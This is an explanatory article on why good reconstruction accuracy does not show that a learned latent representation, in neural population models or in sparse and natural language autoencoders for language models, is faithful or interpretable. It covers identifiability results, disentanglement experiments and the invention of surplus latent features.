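# Why good reconstruction does not show that a learned model's latent representation is faithful or interpretable

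## What does reconstruction accuracy measure, and what would a faithful latent be?

A latent variable model explains measurements through quantities that nobody measured, called latent variables or the latent. Neuroscientists fit such models to recordings of many neurons, hoping that a handful of latent variables will capture what a brain circuit computes. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, fit them to the numbers inside a language model. Both fields usually judge a model by its reconstruction accuracy, which is how closely its output matches the data it received. A high score does not by itself show that the latent matches the circuit or network behind the data, though it is often treated as evidence that it does.

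### From data to latent and back

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the data, x, into a latent, z, and a readout, g, which turns z into an output, x̂ = g(z). Many papers call the readout the decoder. A loss function measures how far x̂ is from x, and training adjusts the encoder and readout together to reduce the loss. A model with an unrestricted latent could copy its input, so designers restrict the latent, traditionally by making it smaller than the data, as Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

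In models of neural recordings, x is a table of spike counts, the number of times each neuron fired in each short slice of time. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design. An encoder network computes a starting value for z from a stretch of spike counts. A learned rule then updates z at each time step, and the readout converts each z into a firing rate for every neuron.

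A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations, the vectors of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer for one position in its input. The SAE's latent is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given activation, and each number sets how much of one learned direction goes into the output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses English text as its latent instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in a short text, and a second, truncated copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

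### What the scores compare

The simplest score is squared error: take the gap between each number in x and its reconstruction, square it, and add up the squares. The total depends on the units of the data, so researchers usually divide it by a baseline. This gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which some papers call explained variance:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of always predicting the mean)

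The four measurements 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5. A model that always outputs 5 has squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, a total of 20. A model that outputs 3, 4, 6 and 7 has squared errors of 1, 0, 0 and 1, a total of 2, so its FVE is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, always outputting the mean scores 0, and a model that does worse than the mean scores below 0. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

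Spike counts are small whole numbers that vary a good deal by chance, so neuroscientists prefer to score predictions of them with the Poisson log-likelihood. It measures how probable the recorded counts would be if each neuron fired at random around the rate the model predicts. For a predicted count λ and a recorded count x, it equals x ln λ − λ − ln(x!). If a neuron fires twice in one time slice, a prediction of 2 scores −1.31, and a prediction of 0.5 scores −2.58, which is worse. Training raises the sum of these terms over all neurons and time slices. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark for such models, converts the sum into bits per spike by subtracting the log-likelihood of a constant prediction at each neuron's average rate, then dividing by the number of spikes and by ln 2. A positive value means that the model predicts the counts better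 than the average rates do.

All these formulas depend on z only through the model's output. Any model that outputs 3, 4, 6 and 7 in the example above therefore scores 0.9, whether its latent is the room's temperature or an arbitrary code.

Many training losses contain an extra term for z. The usual SAE loss adds a penalty on the total size of the latent numbers, which drives most of them to zero. NLA training adds a penalty that keeps the text close in style to its early training examples. Such terms restrict what form z may take, but they do not compare z with a true value, because none is available in training. Šekrst and Geld write that FVE "compares vectors rather than claims". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable, or to be related in meaning to what the activation contains.

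Pei and colleagues deliberately left the latent out of their score. Different assumptions about neural activity lead to differently built models that all look correct, so they chose a score that depends only on predicted activity and can rank any of them. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that the benchmark does not examine the latents of even the top-ranked models.

### Faithful to the world or to the network

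Calling a latent faithful means little until one says what it matches. The target may be the process that generated the data, such as a brain circuit or a physical system, or it may be the internal state of a trained network.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made this distinction for a related problem, dividing the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. One method gives body mass index no credit because the model never uses it, while another gives it some because it correlates with inputs the model does use. Chen and colleagues argue that each method is right for a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responded to, whereas a biologist looking for the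 genes behind a drug response wants to understand the mechanism in the patient and cares little about the particular model.

The same choice of target arises for latents. The target of a model of neural recordings is the circuit. The target of an SAE or an NLA is the network whose activations it reconstructs, including that network's mistakes. If a language model encodes Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful latent must also encode Sydney, even though the correct answer is Canberra.

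When the target is a network, faithfulness can mean matching what an activation contains or matching what the network does with it. Šekrst and Geld use the stricter sense, in which an explanation is faithful only if the role it gives a state is the role that state plays in producing the output. By this standard, an explanation can describe an activation's content correctly and still be unfaithful.

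### Readable is a separate matter

An interpretable latent is one that a person can understand and use correctly, but it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on it.

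An NLA's latent can be easy to read but wrong. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, its output may include the claim that the passage mentions a particular king when it does not. Conversely, a latent that exactly copies the activation would leave nothing out, add nothing and have an FVE of 1, but a reader would learn nothing from its thousands of raw numbers.

Researchers use "interpretable" more loosely than this. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) call a model interpretable when it recovers the dynamics and readout behind simulated data, but they also apply the word to simple, low-dimensional latents. The two properties tend to occur together in their experiments, but on real data a latent may be simple because it is wrong.

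### Differences that do no harm

A faithful z need not equal the true latent number for number, because the order of the latent variables is arbitrary and their units usually are too. Researchers disagree about which other differences are acceptable. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six families of change that researchers treat as harmless when they compare networks: reordering, rotation (including reflection), uniform rescaling, shifting by a constant, any invertible linear map, and any invertible affine map (an invertible linear map followed by a shift).

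One argument for treating two representations as equivalent when they differ only by an invertible linear map is that the network's next linear layer could undo the map, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reject this argument and would ignore rotation and uniform rescaling but not linear maps in general. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the objection is that if a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, ignoring all invertible linear maps makes practically any two representations count as equal. Even rotation can matter, because if one axis of a word representation runs from "dark" to "bright", rotating the axes destroys the meaning that made them useful.

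The dispute has no general answer because the harm depends on what someone does with the latent. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which an object has a position p and the light has a brightness b. Suppose a model learns u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (p − b)/√2 instead. Anyone who reads both u and v can recover p and b exactly, so prediction does not suffer. But if a controller raises u by √2 and leaves v fixed, the object moves by one unit and the light also brightens by one unit, because p = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. To move only the object, the controller would have to change u and v together in the right proportion, which cannot be read off the model. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each learned variable to equal one true variable, up to order and sign.

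*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) sets a weaker requirement. It treats any invertible linear map as harmless, arguing that the learned concepts remain the same in principle and can still be used to generate data with chosen properties. Both positions are reasonable. A claim of faithfulness should specify which differences are acceptable, based on the intended use.

### The inference in steps

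With these terms in place, the reasoning from a good score to a good latent runs as follows:

1. The model's output fits the data closely.
2. A latent whose output fits that closely must match the target, apart from harmless differences.
3. So this latent matches the target.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and researchers can measure the fit. The weak premise is that a close fit requires a matching latent. People seldom argue for it and often don't state it. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) did state it for neural population models, whose standard use assumes that if x̂ is close to x, then the inferred latent, dynamics and readout are close to the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same "implicit premise" in work on SAEs.

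Korznikov and colleagues also explain the appeal of reconstruction accuracy. An SAE may use only a few directions for each activation, so if those directions were wrong, the reconstruction should be much worse. This is a fair argument, but it depends on how much the restriction rules out, and in their simulated data it ruled out too little. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the true features. In neuroscience, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, likewise conclude that even near-perfect reconstruction does not imply correct dynamics. Both results are possible because different latents can produce the same output, or outputs too similar for the score to distinguish.

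Poor reconstruction is stronger evidence against a latent than good reconstruction is for it. A model that reconstructs badly has missed something in the data, which Versteeg and colleagues call underfitting, and researchers are right to distrust its latent. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry when comparing whole networks. If two classifiers give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference. But two classifiers with similar outputs may represent their inputs quite differently. Reconstruction accuracy can therefore rule out candidate models, but many may remain.

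### Why researchers simulate

The direct way to test the weak premise is to compare the latent with the truth, but the truth is usually unavailable. An electrode array records spikes from some of the neurons in a circuit and does not measure the circuit's latent state. Researchers can inspect all of a language model's activations, but they have no list of the features the network really uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether a model suspected it was being tested, because they had no independent record of such a belief. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that researchers must assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

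Simulation avoids this problem because the true latent is known. In their 2023 experiments, Versteeg and colleagues took a known system of equations in three variables, computed its path over time, converted the path into firing rates for twelve simulated neurons, and drew random spikes at those rates. The models under test received only the spikes. The experimenters then compared each inferred latent with the true path using State R², the share of the inferred latent's variation that an affine map of the true latent can account for. A low value means that the model contains structure the true system lacks. A latent that captured only part of the true one would also score well, so they read State R² together with reconstruction.

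SAE researchers use much the same method. They choose a set of feature directions, add a few together at random to make each artificial activation, and test whether the SAE recovers the directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that researchers can compute an SAE's true quality only on synthetic models, and uses one with 16,384 known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures reconstruction and feature recovery separately. It uses explained variance for reconstruction, and for recovery it pairs the learned directions with the true ones and measures how well they align.

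What a simulation can show depends on how closely it resembles the real case. Versteeg and colleagues criticize many standard test systems in neuroscience for receiving little or no outside input and performing no task, unlike a brain circuit. They also warn that choices in simulating data can change which model comes out best. Synthetic tests of SAEs have had a similar problem. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier tests typically gave the SAE about twice as many directions as the activation has dimensions. SAEs in practical use have 32 to 256 times as many, which makes the true features much harder to recover.

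## Why can different latents reconstruct the same data equally well?

A model's reconstruction depends on its latent and readout together. If the latent changes and the readout changes to compensate, the output and the reconstruction score stay the same. Anyone who has one latent that fits the data can therefore construct any number of others that fit equally well.

### Changing the latent and the readout together

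Take a model with latent z and readout g, so that its output is x̂ = g(z). Choose any function h that has an inverse, h⁻¹. Define a new latent z′ = h(z), and a new readout g′ that first applies h⁻¹ and then g. The new output is

g′(z′) = g(h⁻¹(h(z))) = g(z) = x̂.

The encoder only needs to apply h as a last step. The two models then give identical outputs on every input, including new data.

The function h can do more than reorder or rescale the variables. Suppose z has two variables and h(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁²). The latent (2, 1) becomes (2, 5), and (3, 1) becomes (3, 10). In the first model the second variable stays at 1 while the first changes, but in the new model both change. The new readout subtracts the square of the first variable and then applies the old readout, so the reconstructions are identical. A researcher would reach a different conclusion about what the second variable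 represents in each model.

An injective readout does not remove this ambiguity. If g sends different latents to different outputs, then so does g′, because different values of z′ correspond to different values of z. Injectivity instead rules out latent activity that the readout ignores. Versteeg and colleagues use an injective readout but still call the search for a unique latent system futile, and they settle for a simple, low-dimensional description.

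### Latents that follow a rule over time

A latent with dynamics has to obey an update rule as well as produce the right output, which might seem to pin it down. But the rule can change too. If z follows z(t+1) = f(z(t)), then the new latent follows

z′(t+1) = h(f(h⁻¹(z′(t)))).

The new rule converts the new latent back to the old one, takes one step with the old rule, and converts the result. For example, if the old rule adds 1 at each step, z runs 0, 1, 2, 3. With h(z) = 2^z, the new latent runs 1, 2, 4, 8, and its rule is to double. The new readout takes the base-2 logarithm and then applies the old readout. The two models always produce the same outputs, even though one describes a circuit whose activity rises by a constant amount at each step and the other a circuit whose activity grows exponentially.

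The two models still share some features. Each state that the old rule leaves unchanged corresponds to one that the new rule leaves unchanged, so both models have the same number of fixed points. A cycle that repeats every ten steps in one model also repeats every ten steps in the other. Distances, speeds and straight lines are generally not preserved, so claims about them need evidence beyond the fit.

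Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, use the same construction to prove that autoencoders can reproduce the motion of a system whose data lie on a curved surface. The result covers almost all of the surface, for as long as the motion stays in the covered part. They also prove that no continuous encoder and readout with a single latent variable can accurately reconstruct every point on a circle, even though a circle is one-dimensional. The encoder has to cut the circle somewhere, and points on either side of the cut end up at opposite ends of the latent. The average error can still be arbitrarily small, because the large errors fall on a tiny arc around the cut. A latent can therefore have the wrong shape even when the average error is very low.

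### Rotating Gaussian factors

Many models also assume a distribution for the latent z. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), this distribution is called the prior, and it usually makes the latent variables independent standard Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This assumption rules out most choices of h, but not rotations.

Rotating two such variables by 45 degrees gives

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

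The point (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71). Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new variables are again independent standard Gaussians. Each one mixes the two old variables, like the mixtures of position and brightness that Zheng and colleagues want to avoid, but the new pair fits the data and matches the prior as well as the old pair does.

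Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where they call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting. The means and covariances of Gaussian data fully determine their distribution. Ten measurements have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but the matrix that maps ten latent variables to ten measurements has 100 entries, so the data cannot determine them all.

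More data would not help. Hyvärinen and colleagues call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 2 and σ = 4. A million tosses would give a more precise estimate of that probability but could not determine μ.

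### Independent factors that are not Gaussian

The rotation works because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged. This isn't true of two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, which fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where one variable must be zero when the other is at its extreme, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding independent non-Gaussian factors, uses this dependence to rule out such rotations. If the readout is linear and invertible, ICA can recover the factors up to their order, sign and scale.

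The ambiguity returns when the readout can be nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved that infinitely many solutions exist if the readout can be any function. Their main construction, which goes back to Georges Darmois, can be illustrated with heights and weights. We can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height, and the two together determine the exact weight. But we could equally keep the weight and replace the height with its percentile among people of the same weight, or start from some combination of the two. Each choice gives two independent factors that reconstruct the data perfectly, and they cannot all be the factors that produced the data. Assuming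 a particular distribution for the factors does not help, because we can transform each one to have that distribution.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied this to disentanglement, the goal of having each latent variable follow a single true factor, such as an object's size or colour. They proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with densities, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. One such function converts each variable to its percentile and then to the matching value of a standard Gaussian, rotates the results, and converts them back. Applied to the even square above, it mixes up the contents but leaves the square even. A training method that receives only the data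 cannot distinguish the old variables from the new ones, and a latent that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

The theorem is about arbitrary data. Real images have structure, and a particular network might happen to learn the true factors, but the theorem rules out that the fit alone leads it to them. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn the true factors in practice.

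### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested six variants of the VAE, each with an extra training term meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each variant at six strengths of that term, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement that require knowledge of the true factors.

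On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. The variant and the strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a run with a poor setting to outscore a run with a good one.

They then looked for a way to pick out the better models without the true factors. Neither reconstruction error nor the other scores that researchers can compute from unlabelled data worked. Some of these scores correlated with disentanglement in some cases, but not consistently. Reusing good settings from a labelled data set helped little. When only the seed changed, the reused setting matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% with a new data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

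The images were toy-like, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of strengths in advance, so other settings might have done better. The measures also use somewhat different definitions of disentanglement. These limits matter more for how good the models could have been than for the selection problem, which would be at least as hard with real data and more settings.

### Extra observations that can settle the matter

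To make a latent identifiable, researchers must add an assumption or a measurement that rules out other latents that fit the data equally well. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that a VAE with any fixed prior is unidentifiable, then lets the prior depend on an additional observed variable, u, such as a class label or the segment of a recording that a sample comes from. The paper assumes that the latent variables are independent at each value of u and that their distributions change with u.

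In the rotation example, suppose that both variances are 1 in the first segment of a recording, but z₁ has variance 4 in the second. The rotated variables then have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second segment, so they are no longer independent there and the model excludes them. If only the means differed between segments, the covariance would be 0 in both and the rotation would remain possible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception cannot be avoided for Gaussian latents.

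Their theorem also requires an injective readout, a mild condition on the noise, latent distributions from a broad family that includes the Gaussian, and enough different values of u. Five latent variables whose means and variances both change require at least 11 values of u, and the changes must not duplicate one another. Under further smoothness conditions, the model recovers each variable, though the order may differ and each variable's scale may be transformed separately, possibly nonlinearly. In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 segments, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed the result for discrete data, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

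An experimenter can count the values of u, but it is harder to check that the true latents are independent at each value, because nobody measured them. The experimenter can test whether the fitted latents are independent within each segment. A failure would be a warning, but a pass would show only that training achieved its aim of making the fitted latents independent.

Two recent results about the random disturbances that push a latent from one moment to the next illustrate how much depends on this assumption. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) allows Gaussian disturbances to be correlated with one another. It proves that changes in their means and covariances then cannot distinguish the true latent from any invertible linear mixture of it, because such a mixture of correlated Gaussians is also a set of correlated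 Gaussians. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) requires the disturbances to be uncorrelated and lets their sizes change between conditions, which is enough to recover the latent up to order, scale (including sign) and shift.

Labels are not essential. In *Meta-iLaD*, Ye, Piya and colleagues (2026) give their model a few example sequences from the same environment, meaning that the same dynamics produced them. They prove that the latent state, the update rule and the variable that distinguishes environments are identifiable. The experimenter still has to know which sequences belong together, which is easy in a designed experiment but harder in a recording of natural behaviour.

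### Time and intervention

Time order can help identify the factors even without labels. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that factors that evolve independently must be independent across every time lag, and that a percentile construction that treats each sample separately will generally produce latents that are not. But this argument assumes that the factors do not influence one another. In a neural circuit they probably do, and researchers often hope to discover these interactions.

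*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) allows the latent variables to interact. The latent is identifiable up to an affine map if the readout is smooth and injective, the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance at every state, and the dynamics are invertible near at least one point.

The noise largely determines which latent fits the model. Suppose noise is equally likely to push the counting latent from 3 down to 2 or up to 4. The same noise pushes the doubling latent from 8 down to 4 or up to 16. These steps are unequal, which rules out the doubling latent under the model's assumption. But that assumption could also mislead. If the real circuit doubled its activity, with noise that multiplied its state, the model's latent would be the logarithm of that state and would show steady counting. The fit would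 still be perfect, so its quality would not reveal the mistake.

Two other results from 2026 also identify the latents up to an affine map. *Extracting Governing Equations from Latent Dynamics via Multi-View Contrastive Learning* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses several independent noisy measurements of the same latent states. Its theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many measurements, which no experiment provides, although the method worked in simulations that broke some of its assumptions. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats systems that switch between several update rules. It requires the rules to be sufficiently different and limits how flexibly the system may switch. An affine map can still include a 45-degree rotation, which mixes latent variables, so none of these three results guarantees that a single latent variable is meaningful.

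Tolle and colleagues use interventions, such as electrical stimulation, to reduce the remaining ambiguity to the order, scale and shift of the latent variables. Each intervention sets a latent variable to an outside value and cuts its dependence on its own past. The result requires that, for every pair of latent variables, some intervention acts on one and not the other. In the rotation example, holding z₁ at 0 still lets both rotated variables vary with z₂, so the rotated description does not match an intervention on a single variable.

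They tested this on three models of how a brain reaches a decision. Activity decays towards a single resting state in the first, accumulates along a line in the second, and settles into one of two stable states in the third. The three can produce indistinguishable trajectories. After training on simulated recordings with interventions, a nonlinear model recovered all three mechanisms, but a linear model missed the two stable states because no linear system can have them. Interventions therefore cannot make a model recover a mechanism that its assumed form cannot represent. In a real brain, the experimenter also doesn't know whether the injected current completely overrode one latent variable and left the others alone, only when and where it went in.

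### Simpler readouts

Researchers can also limit the readout, so that g′ is no longer allowed. In the 1999 journal paper, as Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, he and Pajunen already proposed an identifiable model with a strongly restricted nonlinearity. Hyvärinen and colleagues review later results for readouts made of linear pieces, and for sparse readouts, in which each latent variable affects only a few measurements. Suppose z₁ affects only neurons 1 to 3 and z₂ only neurons 4 to 6. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all six, so a limit of three neurons per variable excludes it. (Sparse autoencoders limit how many latent variables are active at once, which is a different restriction with its own difficulties.)

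Restrictions on the readout can also be too strict. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the readout's local slopes must form an orthogonal matrix everywhere, the readout can only rotate, reflect and shift the latents, so it cannot be nonlinear.

Data can count against such an assumption. If a nonlinear readout predicts new recordings much better than a linear one with the same number of latent variables, the linear assumption is probably wrong. But a good fit with a sparse readout does not show that the true readout is sparse, because a rotated latent with a dense readout can produce the same outputs.

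### When the fit is only close

All these theorems assume that the model's distribution matches the true one exactly, but trained models only come close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the match is only close. It covers models that predict an output y from an input x, a family that includes language models and image classifiers. Each input has a latent vector f(x), each possible output has a vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole latent space, their latents differ only by an invertible linear map.

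When two models' output probabilities are only nearly equal, their latents can still be very different. Nielsen and colleagues measure the gap between two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. In a two-dimensional counterexample, the output vectors are placed around a circle like the numbers on a clock, and each input's latent points towards its correct output. A second model has the outputs in a different order around the circle. Lengthening the output vectors in both models brings the probability of the same correct answer close to 1 in each. The order of the outputs affects only the small probabilities of wrong answers, which shrink towards zero. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The latents did not move, and a similarity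 score that equals 1 for linearly related latents never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained classifiers with two-dimensional latents on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the first placed trucks between cars and ships, and the second placed them between cars and horses. The similarity score was 0.55. Equally good models can therefore have different latents. However, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was about 1.1, so this example does not show that models with nearly equal predictions can also have different latents.

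Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between models that does guarantee similar latents when it is small. It compares logarithms of probabilities, so unlikely outputs count too. If one model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.00000001, the difference barely affects the KL divergence, but the logarithms are −9.2 and −18.4. This distance measures how much such differences in logarithms vary across inputs and outputs, after rescaling. The dissimilarity of the latents is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that allows for linear maps. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of latent dimensions.

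The guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, too large for the guarantee to help. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar latents, even where the bound was too loose to apply, so large models may learn similar latents more often than the theorem guarantees.

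Anyone can compute this distance between two trained models. Computing it between a model and the process that generated the data would require the true probabilities of very rare outputs, which a data set with one label per input does not contain.

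## When does a model invent latent features that its output does not require?

The equivalent models described so far rearrange the same number of latent variables. A model can also have more latent variables than the system behind the data, and use the extra ones to represent activity that never took place in that system. Versteeg and colleagues (2026) call this feature invention. It is the opposite of underfitting, in which a model misses real features. Invented features can also improve the fit to new data, unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes noise in its training data and does worse on new data.

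A model can invent latent features when its readout does not use part of the latent or is too rigid for the shape of the data.

### Latent activity that costs nothing

Many common readouts are not injective, so different latents can give the same output. Suppose a linear readout converts ten latent variables into the firing rates of twelve neurons, and all its weights on the tenth variable are zero. That variable can take any value without changing the predicted rates. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can also map very different latents to the same output.

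Unread activity would be harmless clutter if it had no other effect. But these models also contain a generator, the learned rule that moves the latent from one time step to the next, and the generator uses the whole latent. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) argue that training can therefore reward invented activity. Their argument has four steps:

1. The loss compares predicted firing rates with recorded spikes, so unread activity does not raise it.
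2. The generator computes the next latent from both the read and the unread variables, so unread activity now can change the predictions later.
3. If those later predictions improve, the loss falls, and training strengthens the unread activity that helped.
4. The data contain nothing that would count against this activity, because it never appears in the output directly.

For example, suppose the true system has one variable, which we observe directly, and each step takes its square root, adds 1 and squares the result. Starting from 1, the system produces 4, 9 and 16. We fit a model whose output is z₁ and whose generator can only make affine updates (a linear map plus a shift). With one latent variable, the update z₁ → az₁ + b has to turn 1 into 4 and 4 into 9, which requires a = 5/3 and b = 7/3. The next value is then 17⅓ instead of 16, so one latent variable is not enough to reproduce the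 sequence.

Now add a second latent variable, which the readout ignores, and use these updates:

z₁ → z₁ + z₂ and z₂ → z₂ + 2.

Starting from (1, 3), the latent moves to (4, 5), (9, 7) and (16, 9). The output is 1, 4, 9, 16, and it stays correct however long the sequence runs. Anyone inspecting the model would find a two-dimensional linear mechanism in which one variable grows by 2 at each step and is added to the other, but the true mechanism is one-dimensional and nonlinear. The extra variable makes up for a generator that is too simple to express the true rule.

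### A readout too rigid for the data

Suppose one true variable z drives two neurons, with outputs y = (z, z²). As z changes, the outputs trace a parabola, which a linear readout with one latent variable cannot fit because it can only produce points on a straight line. With two latent variables, z₁ = z and z₂ = z², the linear readout fits perfectly. The generator must then keep z₂ equal to z₁². If z rises by 1 at each time step, for example, the generator must update z₂ to z₂ + 2z₁ + 1.

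Here the readout is injective, so it ignores nothing in the latent state. Requiring injectivity would therefore not remove the extra dimension, but a more flexible readout would. In the workshop version of *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2024) treat a readout's rigidity as a separate problem from non-injectivity. They warn that a linear readout can make simple dynamics on a curved surface look complex and high-dimensional.

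*Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics* (2024) describes the same exchange in models that relate neural activity to behaviour, where a modeller can replace a nonlinear readout by adding latent states and moving the nonlinearity into the update rule. In the paper's data sets, models that were nonlinear only in the behaviour readout were always among the best, and models with more nonlinear parts did not do considerably better. This favours the simpler description but, as the paper acknowledges, does not rule out the others.

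A more flexible readout, such as an MLP, can follow the parabola, but it can also learn to ignore latent variables, which allows the model to invent features that its output does not require. A readout that avoids both problems has to be nonlinear and injective.

### Measuring surplus structure

State R² is the share of the inferred latent's variation that an affine map of the true latent explains, and it falls when a model has surplus structure. In the parabola example, the true latent z runs from −2 to 2 in whole steps, and the inferred variables are z₁ = z and z₂ = z². The map explains all of z₁ and none of z₂, because z² has no linear relationship to z over that range, so state R² averages 0.5. A map from the inferred latent back to the true one would score 1 despite the surplus structure, because z is one of the two inferred variables.

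State R² can still be high when the model's mechanism is false. In the sequence of squares, z₂ takes the values 3, 5, 7 and 9 while the true variable takes 1, 4, 9 and 16. A straight line explains 97% of the variation in z₂, so State R² is about 0.98, even though the model has the wrong rule and one dimension too many.

With real recordings, nobody has the true latent, so researchers need measures that use only the fitted model. For linear readouts, Versteeg and colleagues (2023) used the effective rank, which estimates how many independent latent directions reach the output. A standard matrix calculation gives the strength with which the readout transmits each direction, known as its singular value. Dividing each strength by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

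effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

A readout that transmits three directions equally and ignores seven has an effective rank of 3. Weak directions count for less than one each, so a readout that transmits two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has an effective rank of 1.38.

For nonlinear readouts, they measured cycle consistency by training a separate network to recover the inferred latent variables from the model's own predicted log firing rates and computing the R² of the recovery. If the readout ignores a latent variable, this network can predict it only from its relationship to the others.

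A readout might instead shrink a latent variable until its effect is tiny but not zero. Suppose z₂ enters a log firing rate only as 0.001z₂. A network with access to the exact log rates could multiply by 1,000 and recover z₂. But if we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the log rate, the same multiplication produces errors of around 10. Versteeg and colleagues therefore repeated the test at several noise levels between 0.01 and 0.5. As the noise grows, less information about the latent variables should be lost if the readout transmits them clearly.

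### Recurrent networks and neural ODEs

The same group had already found surplus dynamics in a widely used type of model. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath, 2022) introduced State R² and compared two generators, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a common recurrent network, and a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). In a neural ODE, a network computes how fast the latent is changing and adds the change to the current latent.

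A GRU also needs more latent variables to follow a more complicated update rule. A neural ODE does not, because the modeller can enlarge the network that computes the change without adding latent variables.

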